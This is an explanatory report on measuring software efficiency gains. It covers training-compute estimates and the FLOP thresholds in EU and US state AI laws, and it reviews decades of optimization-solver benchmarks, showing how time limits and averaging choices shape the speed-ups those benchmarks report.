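# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains, and what they mean for AI rules based on training compute

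## What an efficiency gain is, and why some AI laws count operations

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation a program needs to reach a given result. An efficiency gain comes from finding a method that reaches the same result with less computation, not from using faster computers. Such gains have built up over decades in optimization software, which airlines use to plan schedules and grid operators use to decide which power plants to run. Artificial intelligence developers can also often match an older model with a smaller training run. The size of these gains also matters for law, because the European Union and several US states now attach duties to AI models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

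The unit in these laws is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication or addition. A FLOP total is a count of operations. It is easy to confuse with operations per second, a measure of speed that chip makers also quote.

### Hardware, spending and software

A developer can get better results from computing in three ways. Hardware progress means chips perform more operations per second or per dollar. Higher spending buys more operations at the current price. Software progress means the same result takes fewer operations.

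Suppose a training run takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and a rented machine performs 10^15 operations per second at $2 an hour. The machine performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the run takes 1,000 hours and costs $2,000. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Operations | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 × 10^21 | $2,000 | Baseline |
| Chips run twice as fast for the same hourly price | 3.6 × 10^21 | $1,000 | Same as baseline |
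| Budget triples | 1.08 × 10^22 | $6,000 | Probably better |
| New method needs a quarter of the operations | 9 × 10^20 | $500 | Same as baseline |

The three effects multiply. A developer who spends $6,000 on the faster chips gets 2.16 × 10^22 operations, six times the original number. If the new method reduces the operations needed by the same proportion at this larger scale, matching the result with the old method would take 24 times the original number. A count of operations includes the sixfold increase but not the fourfold gain from the new method.

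Real forecasts of computing growth also separate these terms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts how many models will cross legal thresholds. In one estimate it uses, the world's stock of AI chips grows 1.35-fold a year and the chips' efficiency grows 1.65-fold, so available computation grows roughly 2.25-fold. The share used for AI work also grows 1.5-fold a year as leading developers build data centers, so the total computation used for AI work grows about 3.4-fold a year. Chip efficiency is the hardware term, and the other two largely reflect spending. The estimate excludes better training methods, which would be an additional gain.

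Engineers can speed up a program by rewriting its code so that the chip spends less time waiting for data. The chip then performs more operations per second, but the total number of operations for the job stays the same. This software improvement therefore doesn't show up in an operation count, although it shows up fully when the old and new code are timed on the same machine. The difference matters when comparing fields, because solver researchers mostly report running times, while AI researchers mostly estimate operations.

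### What a solver does, and what it proves

A solver is a program that finds the best solution to a planning problem stated mathematically and proves that it is the best. A very small scheduling problem can illustrate both tasks.

A help desk needs at least one person on duty in the morning, the afternoon and the evening. Staff can work shift A (morning and afternoon), shift B (afternoon and evening) or shift C (morning and evening, with a long break). Every shift costs $200. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the number of people on each. The manager wants to make 200 × (*a* + *b* + *c*) as small as possible, subject to these requirements:

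- morning: *a* + *c* ≥ 1
- afternoon: *a* + *b* ≥ 1
- evening: *b* + *c* ≥ 1

None of the three numbers may be negative. This is a linear program, or LP, because the cost and the requirements only multiply these numbers by constants and add the results. If fractions are allowed, the cheapest plan puts half a person on each shift and costs $300. No valid plan costs less, because adding the three requirements gives 2 × (*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so every valid plan uses at least 1.5 shifts, and the half-person plan uses exactly 1.5.

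But a shift cannot be staffed by half a person. Requiring some of the quantities to be whole numbers makes the problem a mixed integer linear program, or MILP. The best plan now uses two shifts, for instance one A and one B, and costs $400. A solver can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. If nobody works shift A, someone must work C to cover the morning and someone must work B to cover the afternoon, which costs $400. If somebody works shift A, another person must still cover the evening, which again costs at least $400.

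Specialists call this procedure branch and bound. The solver keeps track of the cheapest plan it has found and of a lower bound, a cost that no plan can beat. The proof that the plan is optimal is complete when its cost meets the bound or, in practice, comes within a small tolerance of it. A program that found the two-person schedule immediately and stopped there would have the right answer but no proof that it was optimal.

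There is also a shorter proof. The LP shows that every plan needs at least 1.5 shifts, and since the number of shifts must be whole, every plan needs at least 2. A solver that applies this rounding argument never has to split the problem, so it proves the same answer in fewer steps on any computer. That is a software efficiency gain. The saving is trivial for the help desk, but in an instance (the field's word for one concrete problem given to a solver) with thousands of yes-or-no decisions, each split can double the number of cases, and removing splits early can determine whether the run ends in minutes or not at all.

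Proof also makes solvers unusually easy to compare across time. If an old solver and a new one both finish an instance, each has found a plan and proved that it has the minimum cost, so they can be compared by how much work that took. Language models have no equivalent endpoint, so researchers have to choose a level of performance, such as a certain average error in predicting text, and then estimate how many operations each method needs to reach it.

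### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, two quantities largely determine it. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter then accounts for about one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts the next token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters after the prediction costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. Hence the usual estimate:

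training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure as in the guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the example.

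Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and by the operations each chip actually performs per second, which is always below its rated peak. In another of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by the chip time gives about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly half the H100's rated peak in a number format common in training. This method is useful to outsiders who know the size of a data center and the length of a run but not how much text the developer used.

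Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. Training one with a trillion parameters on the same text takes about 10^26 FLOP.

Many current models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. Developers now follow the initial training on text with fine-tuning on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and training favors the successful ones. An estimate based only on the initial text omits the operations used in these later stages, which some laws count.

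### The thresholds in law as of December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. Lawmakers adopted these thresholds mainly because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. As of early December 2026, two thresholds clearly bind developers, one in the European Union and one in California. New York and Illinois have also enacted thresholds, but both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

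**European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high impact capabilities", and it classifies any model with such capabilities as one with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as consolidated to July 27, 2026). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse. These duties also apply to open-source models.

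The European threshold creates only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite its training compute, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

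The Commission's guidelines add a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model that generates language, or images or video from text, is a general-purpose model. That status brings lighter duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they allow exceptions to the 10^23 figure, so a model above it may not count as general-purpose and a model below it may.

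California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's official page, covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who trains partly with integer arithmetic could get different totals under the two laws.

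The statute has two tiers, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

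A frontier developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The operation count determines which companies count as frontier developers, so a company with $50 billion in sales but no model above 10^26 operations has no duties as one.

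New York and Illinois also set the threshold at 10^26 operations, in laws that apply from 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million test almost word for word. The amendments were meant to align the two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two thresholds in its engrossed version, the text before final passage. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The requirements for frameworks and audits start later, according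 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state laws differ mostly in what happens once a developer crosses the thresholds.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
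| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

South Korea may also use a compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act and enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports safety duties for models that meet several criteria at once, one of which is 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the final decree left out the safety provisions in earlier drafts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so readers who need the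 Korean threshold can check the text of Presidential Decree No. 36053.

The European and Californian laws both provide for reviews of their thresholds, but the thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, while training methods improve. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach some level of ability, and a few years later another developer reaches it with a method that needs a quarter as many. The second model can do everything the first can, but it takes only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. If the same ability needs fewer operations each year, a fixed number of operations does not identify a fixed level of ability.

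## Measuring solver progress by running old and new software on the same computer

The most direct way to measure a software gain is to time an old program and a new one on the same problem and the same computer. Optimization is one of the few fields that can do this across decades, because companies have sold solvers in numbered releases since the 1980s, some of the old releases still run, and all of them finish with the same kind of proof.

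In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those from around 2020. They estimated that over those two decades computers became about 20 times faster at this kind of work, while the software became about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer linear programming.

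### The procedure

Koch and colleagues first had to find old solvers that still worked. They used the original executable files of CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and MOSEK 3.2 (2003), which IBM, FICO and MOSEK supplied. These are 32-bit programs, so they can use at most 4 GB of memory. They also failed to run on one of the team's newer systems. The team considers twenty years about as far back as such a test can go.

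To represent each period, they ran every solver they had from that period on each instance and kept the fastest time, rather than following one company's product through time. This is equivalent to always knowing in advance which solver to pick, and the imaginary program that does so is called the virtual best solver. The old one combines CPLEX and Xpress, plus MOSEK for LP. The new one combines CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LP.

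This choice was made because solvers have different strengths. In tests around 2010, the three leading commercial solvers had roughly the same average running time on a public set of MILP instances, but on a single instance the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Comparing one product with its own successor would mix the field's progress with one company's successes and failures. But Koch and colleagues noted in a talk on the study that this choice makes it much harder to explain where a gain came from.

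Both groups of solvers ran at their default settings on a modern desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7 processor. The computer had to be modern because current solvers no longer come in versions for 32-bit computers. The team ran each new solver once on a single thread (one stream of instructions) and once on up to eight threads in parallel, and kept the better result. The old solvers used one thread, except for one family of LP methods in Xpress and MOSEK.

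The software factors of 9 and 50 therefore include the benefit of spreading work over several cores. That benefit comes from software, since programmers had to redesign the algorithms to get it. But eight threads finish sooner by doing more operations per second, and they may well do more operations in total. The two factors measure the reduction in running time, and the reduction in operations is probably smaller.

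Timing both programs on one machine removes the effect of hardware, so the team measured that effect separately by running unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the i7. In one test, CPLEX 7.0 solved 33 LP instances with its barrier method, and the i7 was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. The other test used the part of CPLEX that solves network-flow problems. The old and new releases took exactly the same number of steps on all 16 instances, so this code had apparently not changed in twenty years.

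| Computer | CPLEX release | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium III | 7.0 | 1,145.92 |
| i7, otherwise idle | 7.0 | 55.56 |
| i7, otherwise idle | 12.10 | 55.83 |
| i7, all cores busy | 12.10 | 121.10 |

Dividing the first time by the second gives 20.6, which is the source of the hardware factor of 20. The two releases took almost the same time on the idle i7, so newer compilers made little difference here. The factor of 20 is a rough average for a lightly loaded machine. When other work kept all the cores busy, the i7 was only about 9.5 times faster than the Pentium III.

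The team dropped instances that ran too quickly to time, because its measurements were precise only to about one second. It also dropped MILP instances that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, since the old ones were unlikely to solve them, and a few that caused numerical trouble. This left 60 LP instances, mostly from a well-known public benchmark, and 339 MILP instances from three editions of MIPLIB, the field's standard collection. Both this filtering and the time limits affect the result.

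Finally, the team divided the old time by the new time for each instance and averaged the resulting speed-ups with a shifted geometric mean. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so speed-ups of 2 and 200 average to 20, compared with 101 for an ordinary average. Using the geometric mean keeps a few enormous speed-ups from dominating the result. To reduce the influence of very small values, the team added a small constant, the shift, to each value before averaging and subtracted it afterwards.

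Averaging over many instances is also necessary because single runs are noisy. The i7 changes its clock speed with its load, and running times on it often varied by 25% or more. Listing the same requirements in a different order can also change a solver's early choices and lead it to search a much larger or smaller tree. Koch and colleagues shuffled each instance ten times and found that the new solvers, on one thread, varied about half as much as the old ones.

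### The results

| | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances in the test | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both old and new within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Software speed-up on those instances | about 9 | about 50 |
| Hardware speed-up | about 20 | about 20 |
| Combined speed-up | about 180 | about 1,000 |

The MILP figure of 50 covers only the 105 instances that the old software could finish in a day. The new software solved each of these in less than three minutes. Of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, 149 (62%) have no old running time to compare with, because none of the old solvers could finish them within 24 hours on the modern machine. (The paper also gives this number as 156 in one place, but only 149 matches its 62%.) The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these instances and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

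Koch and colleagues chose not to calculate a speed-up for these 149 instances, because the result would depend on how long they let the old solvers run. They regard the ability to solve new problems as the larger achievement, and their data support this view. Only 14 instances took the old software between two and 24 hours. A computer twelve times faster would have solved those 14 within a two-hour limit, but none of the other unsolved instances.

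The paper also lists a few instances for which the team ran the old software on the Pentium III and the new software on the i7, so both hardware and software changed. The most extreme is neos1171737, which took the old software 116,745 seconds (more than 32 hours) and the new software 2.67 seconds, a total speed-up of about 43,725 times. If the hardware accounts for a factor of 20, the old software would have needed about 5,840 seconds on the new computer, so the software accounts for a factor of about 2,190.

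The table applies the same division to four more instances. A node is one of the cases into which the solver splits the problem.

| Instance | Old time (s) | New time (s) | Total speed-up | Software part | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 | 1.62 | 33 | 1.7 | 131 | 24 |
| air05 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 | 10 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| qiu | 1,393 | 1.49 | 935 | 47 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
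| cap6000 | 268 | 0.10 | 2,680 | 134 | 16,768 | 1 |
| neos1171737 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 | 2,190 | 28,354 | 1 |

The software column is approximate because the hardware factor differs between instances. If that factor ranged from 16 to 47, as in the barrier test, the software factor for neos1171737 could be anywhere from about 930 to 2,730. For nw04, the old and new solvers both took about two seconds on the i7, which confirms that nearly all of that instance's speed-up came from the hardware.

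### Why MILP gained more than LP

Most of the new MILP methods reduce the number of nodes, and the largest speed-ups in the table are for instances that now need only one node. The old software solved two of the 339 instances without splitting, and the new software solved 25 that way.

One way to do this is to add a cutting plane, a requirement that every whole-number plan meets but some fractional plans break. The rounding argument for the help desk supplies one, *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2. Once the solver adds it to the model, the LP alone gives the correct cost of $400.

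Preprocessing simplifies the model before the search starts. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company that created CPLEX and later headed its competitor Gurobi, gives an example that branch and bound alone cannot solve (Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). The solver must make *x* + *y* as large as possible, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 1. Without the whole-number rule, the best total is 0.5. Branch and bound might split on whether *x* is at most 0 or at least 1, but in both cases *y* can take a fractional value that brings the total back to 0.5. The same happens after every later split, so the search never ends on any computer. Preprocessing divides the requirement by 2 and rounds down, which gives *x* + *y* ≤ 0, so the solver immediately finds that the best total is 0. Bixby found this problem in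 a customer's model with only 51 variables, which had run for 1.4 days and 32 million nodes without progress.

Solvers also gained better heuristics, quick methods for finding good plans without proving anything about them. Finding a good plan early lets the solver discard any case whose lower bound is higher than that plan's cost. Other additions detect symmetry, such as two interchangeable workers who would otherwise double the number of cases. Still others use information from dead ends to avoid repeating them.

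Koch and colleagues could not say how much each method contributed, because the vendors keep many details secret and the methods depend on one another. If preprocessing removes some variables, a later step may then remove more. If someone switches one method off, the others often make up part of the loss. Adding up the effects of single methods would therefore give the wrong total.

An LP has no search tree, so none of these savings in nodes apply to it. LP solvers became faster mainly through better preprocessing, better handling of models in which almost all coefficients are zero, and using several cores. Often a given method in a given solver didn't get faster at all, but the fastest method available in 2020 was faster than the fastest in 2001. With enough time and memory, the old software could also solve nearly every LP that the new software could, which was far from true for MILP.

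The measured speedup also depends on the test period. LP software had made its major advances before Koch and colleagues' test period began, or early in it. According to Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, LP algorithms did not improve significantly between 2004 and about 2015, and then simplex methods, the oldest family of LP algorithms, became about three times faster on large models. A test that started in 1988 would have shown a much larger speedup for LP.

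### The record from 1987 to 2017

Bixby's early studies cover those great advances. Koch and colleagues report that his work on LP from 1987 to 2001 found a thousandfold gain from machines and another thousandfold gain from algorithms, which together reduce a year of computing to about 30 seconds. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Bixby extended the record to 2004 and estimated that, since 1988, machines had made solving 1,600 times faster and algorithms had made it 3,300 times faster. Like the virtual best solver, the algorithm figure uses the fastest available method for each model, but all the methods came from one product.

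Bixby also tested the releases on a single large production-planning model with 1,584,000 variables, using the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 for all of them. The 1988 release of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 release was therefore about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 release. That gain is roughly thirteen times the average for LP, so this model is not typical.

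Several MILP studies also compared releases of CPLEX. Koch and colleagues summarize the main ones.

| Study | Software compared | Instances | Average software speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby and colleagues (2004) | CPLEX 5.0 (1997) and 8.0 (2002) | 758 | about 12 |
| Lodi (2010) | CPLEX 1.2 (1991) and 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) | CPLEX 8.0 (2002) and 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 |
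| Koch and colleagues | Virtual best solvers of about 2001 and 2020 | 105 | about 50 |

The gains on hard problems were much larger than these averages. In the 2004 study, the average speed-up was 528-fold for instances that had taken the older release more than 27 hours. Achterberg and Wunderling found speed-ups of up to 78.6-fold on instances that were hard for CPLEX 8.0. Their overall average of 4.71-fold is also too low, because the old release ran out of time on 732 instances and the new one on 87. Lodi reported that CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of a set of 1,852 instances within 30,000 seconds, while CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1% on the same hardware.

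People also cite a much larger figure for the same two releases. In 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11.0, and ran each on 1,892 models, again with a limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next one, using the models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average gains. The product was over 29,000, more than 400 times Lodi's figure.

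The two calculations treat unsolved models differently. CPLEX 1.2 failed on most of the models, and a direct comparison with CPLEX 11.0 counts each failure as a finish at 30,000 seconds. Bixby's chain compares neighboring versions, and each comparison can include harder models that earlier versions could not solve, so it captures more of the progress. But the comparisons don't all use the same models, and nobody timed a set of problems on which CPLEX 11.0 was 29,000 times faster than CPLEX 1.2. Bixby describes the 29,000 figure as a projection.

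The chain is more useful for showing when progress happened. Most versions brought moderate improvements, but CPLEX 6.5 in 1998 was more than ten times faster than its predecessor. Commercial solvers had used almost nothing from thirty years of published research on cutting planes and related methods, and the CPLEX developers built in as many of those ideas as they could. An earlier jump, of nearly 5.5 times, came in 1994, when one of the simplex methods matured. A long-run average can therefore hide both a period of stagnation and a sudden gain from applying old research.

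Bixby's record continues with Gurobi, whose first version performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0 in 2009. By the company's own tests, version 7.0 was 43 times faster than version 1.0, which brings the combined speedup since 1991 to more than 1.3 million times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which uses Bixby's data as a comparison for AI, points out that he ran a solver company and had an incentive to show large gains. It also argues that the time limit made the older solvers look better than they were, which would make the estimate too low. Berthold, who co-wrote the 2022 study, worked for FICO, the maker of Xpress. But a test that pools competing products gives no vendor much of an advantage, which is a good reason to prefer the study's factor of 50 for the years it covers.

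### New solvers on old computers

Bixby calculated that modern software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern computer. He based this on his estimates of software and hardware progress, and the software estimate comes from the long chain of comparisons.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran such a contest on real machines in a neighboring field, SAT solving, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true, or proves that no such values exist. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* that this problem is famously hard in theory, yet modern programs solve a wide range of practical cases efficiently.

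One team in the contest ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999, and the other ran solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances. The organizers had trouble finding the older solvers and getting them to run. They had to edit old source code before modern compilers would accept it, and one well-known solver survived only as a program that no longer ran.

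They also ran the two remaining combinations. The table gives the number of instances that the virtual best solver of each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 124 | 198 |

Together, the new solvers on the old computer solved 124 instances, the same number as the old solvers on the new computer. Individually, the new solvers did somewhat better, solving an average of 94 instances against 80 for the old ones. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT. Because they measured the number of solved instances, their result can't be converted into a speed-up and compared with the factors of 9 for LP and 50 for MILP.

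By testing on both an old and a new computer, Fichte and colleagues showed that a solver's ranking can depend on the hardware. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT competition in 2019, solved 195 instances on the new computer, more than any other solver. On the old computer it solved only 77, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from tuning solvers to the computers of their time. Koch and colleagues ran all their tests on a modern processor, so their new solvers might have had a smaller lead on a Pentium III.

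### Progress since 2020

The evidence on solvers released after 2020 is more scattered, consisting mostly of comparisons between successive versions and tests of new LP methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total MILP speed-up since the early 2000s, from hardware and software combined, at three to six orders of magnitude. But it takes this range from earlier publications, including the 2022 study, whose factor of 1,000 is the low end.

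Ordinary MILP solvers are still improving. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) compares the latest version of SCIP, an open-source solver, with version 9.2.4. Running times fell by 9% on instances that took at least 100 seconds and by 11% on those that took at least 1,000, or speed-ups of about 1.10 and 1.12. Some of this gain only recovers speed lost to bug fixes, which had made version 9.2.4 slower than 9.0. New companies have also entered the field. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, products from Chinese firms such as Cardinal Operations, Alibaba and Huawei now include some of the top performers in public benchmarks. A new virtual best solver would have to include these products, and could be faster than one would expect from the established products alone.

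The larger change is the use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which AI models are also trained. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used them. GPUs are best at doing the same simple calculation on a lot of data at once. Established LP methods must solve systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, and this work is hard to divide into thousands of equal pieces.

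Newer GPU solvers mostly use a different method, primal-dual hybrid gradient, which Chambolle and Pock introduced in 2011. In the help-desk problem, it would start with a rough staffing plan and a price for covering each period of the day. If the plan leaves the morning short of staff, the method raises the morning price. It adds staff to a shift if the prices of its two periods total more than the shift's $200 cost, and removes staff if they total less. It repeats these small corrections until the plan and prices settle, here at half a person on each shift and $100 for each period. The three prices total $300, the same as the plan's cost, which proves that no cheaper fractional plan exists.

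Each round requires little more than multiplying the model's coefficients by the current plan and prices, which a GPU does very quickly. But the method approaches the answer gradually and may need a great many rounds to get very close, so its speed relative to older methods depends on the accuracy the user demands. The tests in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) therefore use two error tolerances, 10^-4 and 10^-8, and set the same tolerances in Gurobi.

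Progress on these methods has been quick. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) describes an early GPU version that could compete with commercial solvers on certain kinds of large LP. *cuPDLPx* (2025) then improved both the algorithm and its use of the GPU. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) found that the solver HPR-LP was faster than several other GPU solvers on a public benchmark of 49 LP instances.

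GPUs can also help with MILP, because a MILP solver has to solve many similar LPs during its search. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) solved such LPs in large batches on an Nvidia H100 and compared the time with that of a simplex method on 28 processor cores. On eleven MIPLIB instances, the speed-up ranged from 0.6 (the GPU was slower) to 1,251.7, with a median of 15.4. The gain for a complete MILP run would be smaller, because these times cover only the batches of LPs and the solver also does other work.

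None of these GPU speed-ups is a software gain in the 2022 study's sense, because the method and the chip changed together. Running CPLEX 7.0 on an H100 would not isolate the hardware factor either, because the program cannot use a GPU. One way to separate the two is to run the new method on an ordinary processor as well. The difference in speed between the old and new methods on that processor is then the software part, and the difference in the new method's speed between the processor and the GPU is the hardware part. The 2025 overview includes the necessary runs, with versions of the gradient method on both kinds of chip and Gurobi's simplex and barrier methods on the ordinary processor. Even so, the split depends on where the comparison starts. A method that is slow on an ordinary processor may be worth using only because GPUs exist, in which case neither software nor hardware alone accounts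 for the gain.

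## How the choice of problems, time limits and averages changes a measured speed-up

The factor of 50 for MILP covers only the instances that both the old and new solvers finished. Koch and colleagues also calculated the speed-up they would have reported for the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark if they had counted the instances on which the old solvers ran out of time. The old solvers have no running time for these instances, so the calculation needs an assumed value. The simplest choice is the time limit itself. A stricter choice is to count each timeout as ten or a hundred times the limit.

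| Time counted for each timeout | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

All six cases use the same solvers and problems. Koch and colleagues published these numbers to warn that someone can produce almost any speed-up by choosing the time limit, the penalty and the number of instances that the old software cannot solve.

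### A worked example with five instances

Suppose an old and a new solver produce these results on one computer.

| Instance | Old solver | New solver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 1 s | 2 |
| B | 400 s | 20 s | 20 |
| C | 3,000 s | 15 s | 200 |
| D | Unfinished after 24 hours | 60 s | At least 1,440 |
| E | Unfinished after 24 hours | 600 s | At least 144 |

The average speed-up depends on how one treats D and E and on which mean one takes.

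| Treatment of D and E | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Shifted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 74 | 20 | 23 |
| Counted as 1 hour | 58 | 20 | 17 |
| Counted as 24 hours | 361 | 70 | 62 |
| Counted as 10 × 24 hours | 3,212 | 175 | 156 |
| Counted as 100 × 24 hours | 31,724 | 441 | 392 |

Raising the time limit from 1 hour to 24 hours multiplies the assumed old times for D and E by 24. They are two of the five instances, so the geometric mean is multiplied by 24^(2/5), or about 3.6. Each tenfold penalty on those times multiplies the mean by 10^(2/5), or about 2.5. In Koch and colleagues' 24-hour figures, each tenfold penalty multiplies the result by about 4.9. By the same rule, this would mean that old solvers failed on about 69% of the instances, a little more than the 62% in the study.

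Without a penalty, the 24-hour result is a lower limit for these five instances, because the old solver needed at least 24 hours for D and E. The figure of 335 can also be read as a lower limit for its own set of problems. The penalized figures are not lower limits, because they assume that the old solvers would have needed 10 or 100 days, and nobody ran them for that long.

The arithmetic mean of speed-ups is heavily influenced by the largest one, and it can also make each of two solvers look faster than the other. If one solver is twice as fast as its rival on one instance and half as fast on another, its average speed-up is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. The rival's average is also 1.25, so each solver appears to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 for both solvers.

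The last column uses the shifted mean as Mittelmann (2019) defines it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, with a shift of 10 seconds applied to each solver's running times. The speed-up is the old solver's result divided by the new solver's. The shift keeps trivial differences from having much effect. If the new solver took 0.1 seconds on instance A instead of 1 second, no user would care, but the geometric mean speed-up for A, B and C would rise from 20 to 43, while the shifted version would rise only from 23 to 24.

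### Which problems enter the test

Very easy instances pull the average down, because there is little left to gain on them. Dropping A from the example raises the geometric mean of the solved instances from 20 to 63. Koch and colleagues dropped 19 MILP instances that ran too quickly to time. If none of those 19 had sped up, including them would have cut the average from 50 to about 27, though the actual reduction would probably have been smaller. The team also recorded any time below one second as one second, which lowered the average by capping some of the largest speed-ups.

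A comparison can just as easily leave out instances that the new software cannot solve. Koch and colleagues left out twelve of these, so the new solvers' perfect record on the remaining instances is not evidence that they are reliable. Five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when the study appeared, despite a lot of work on them.

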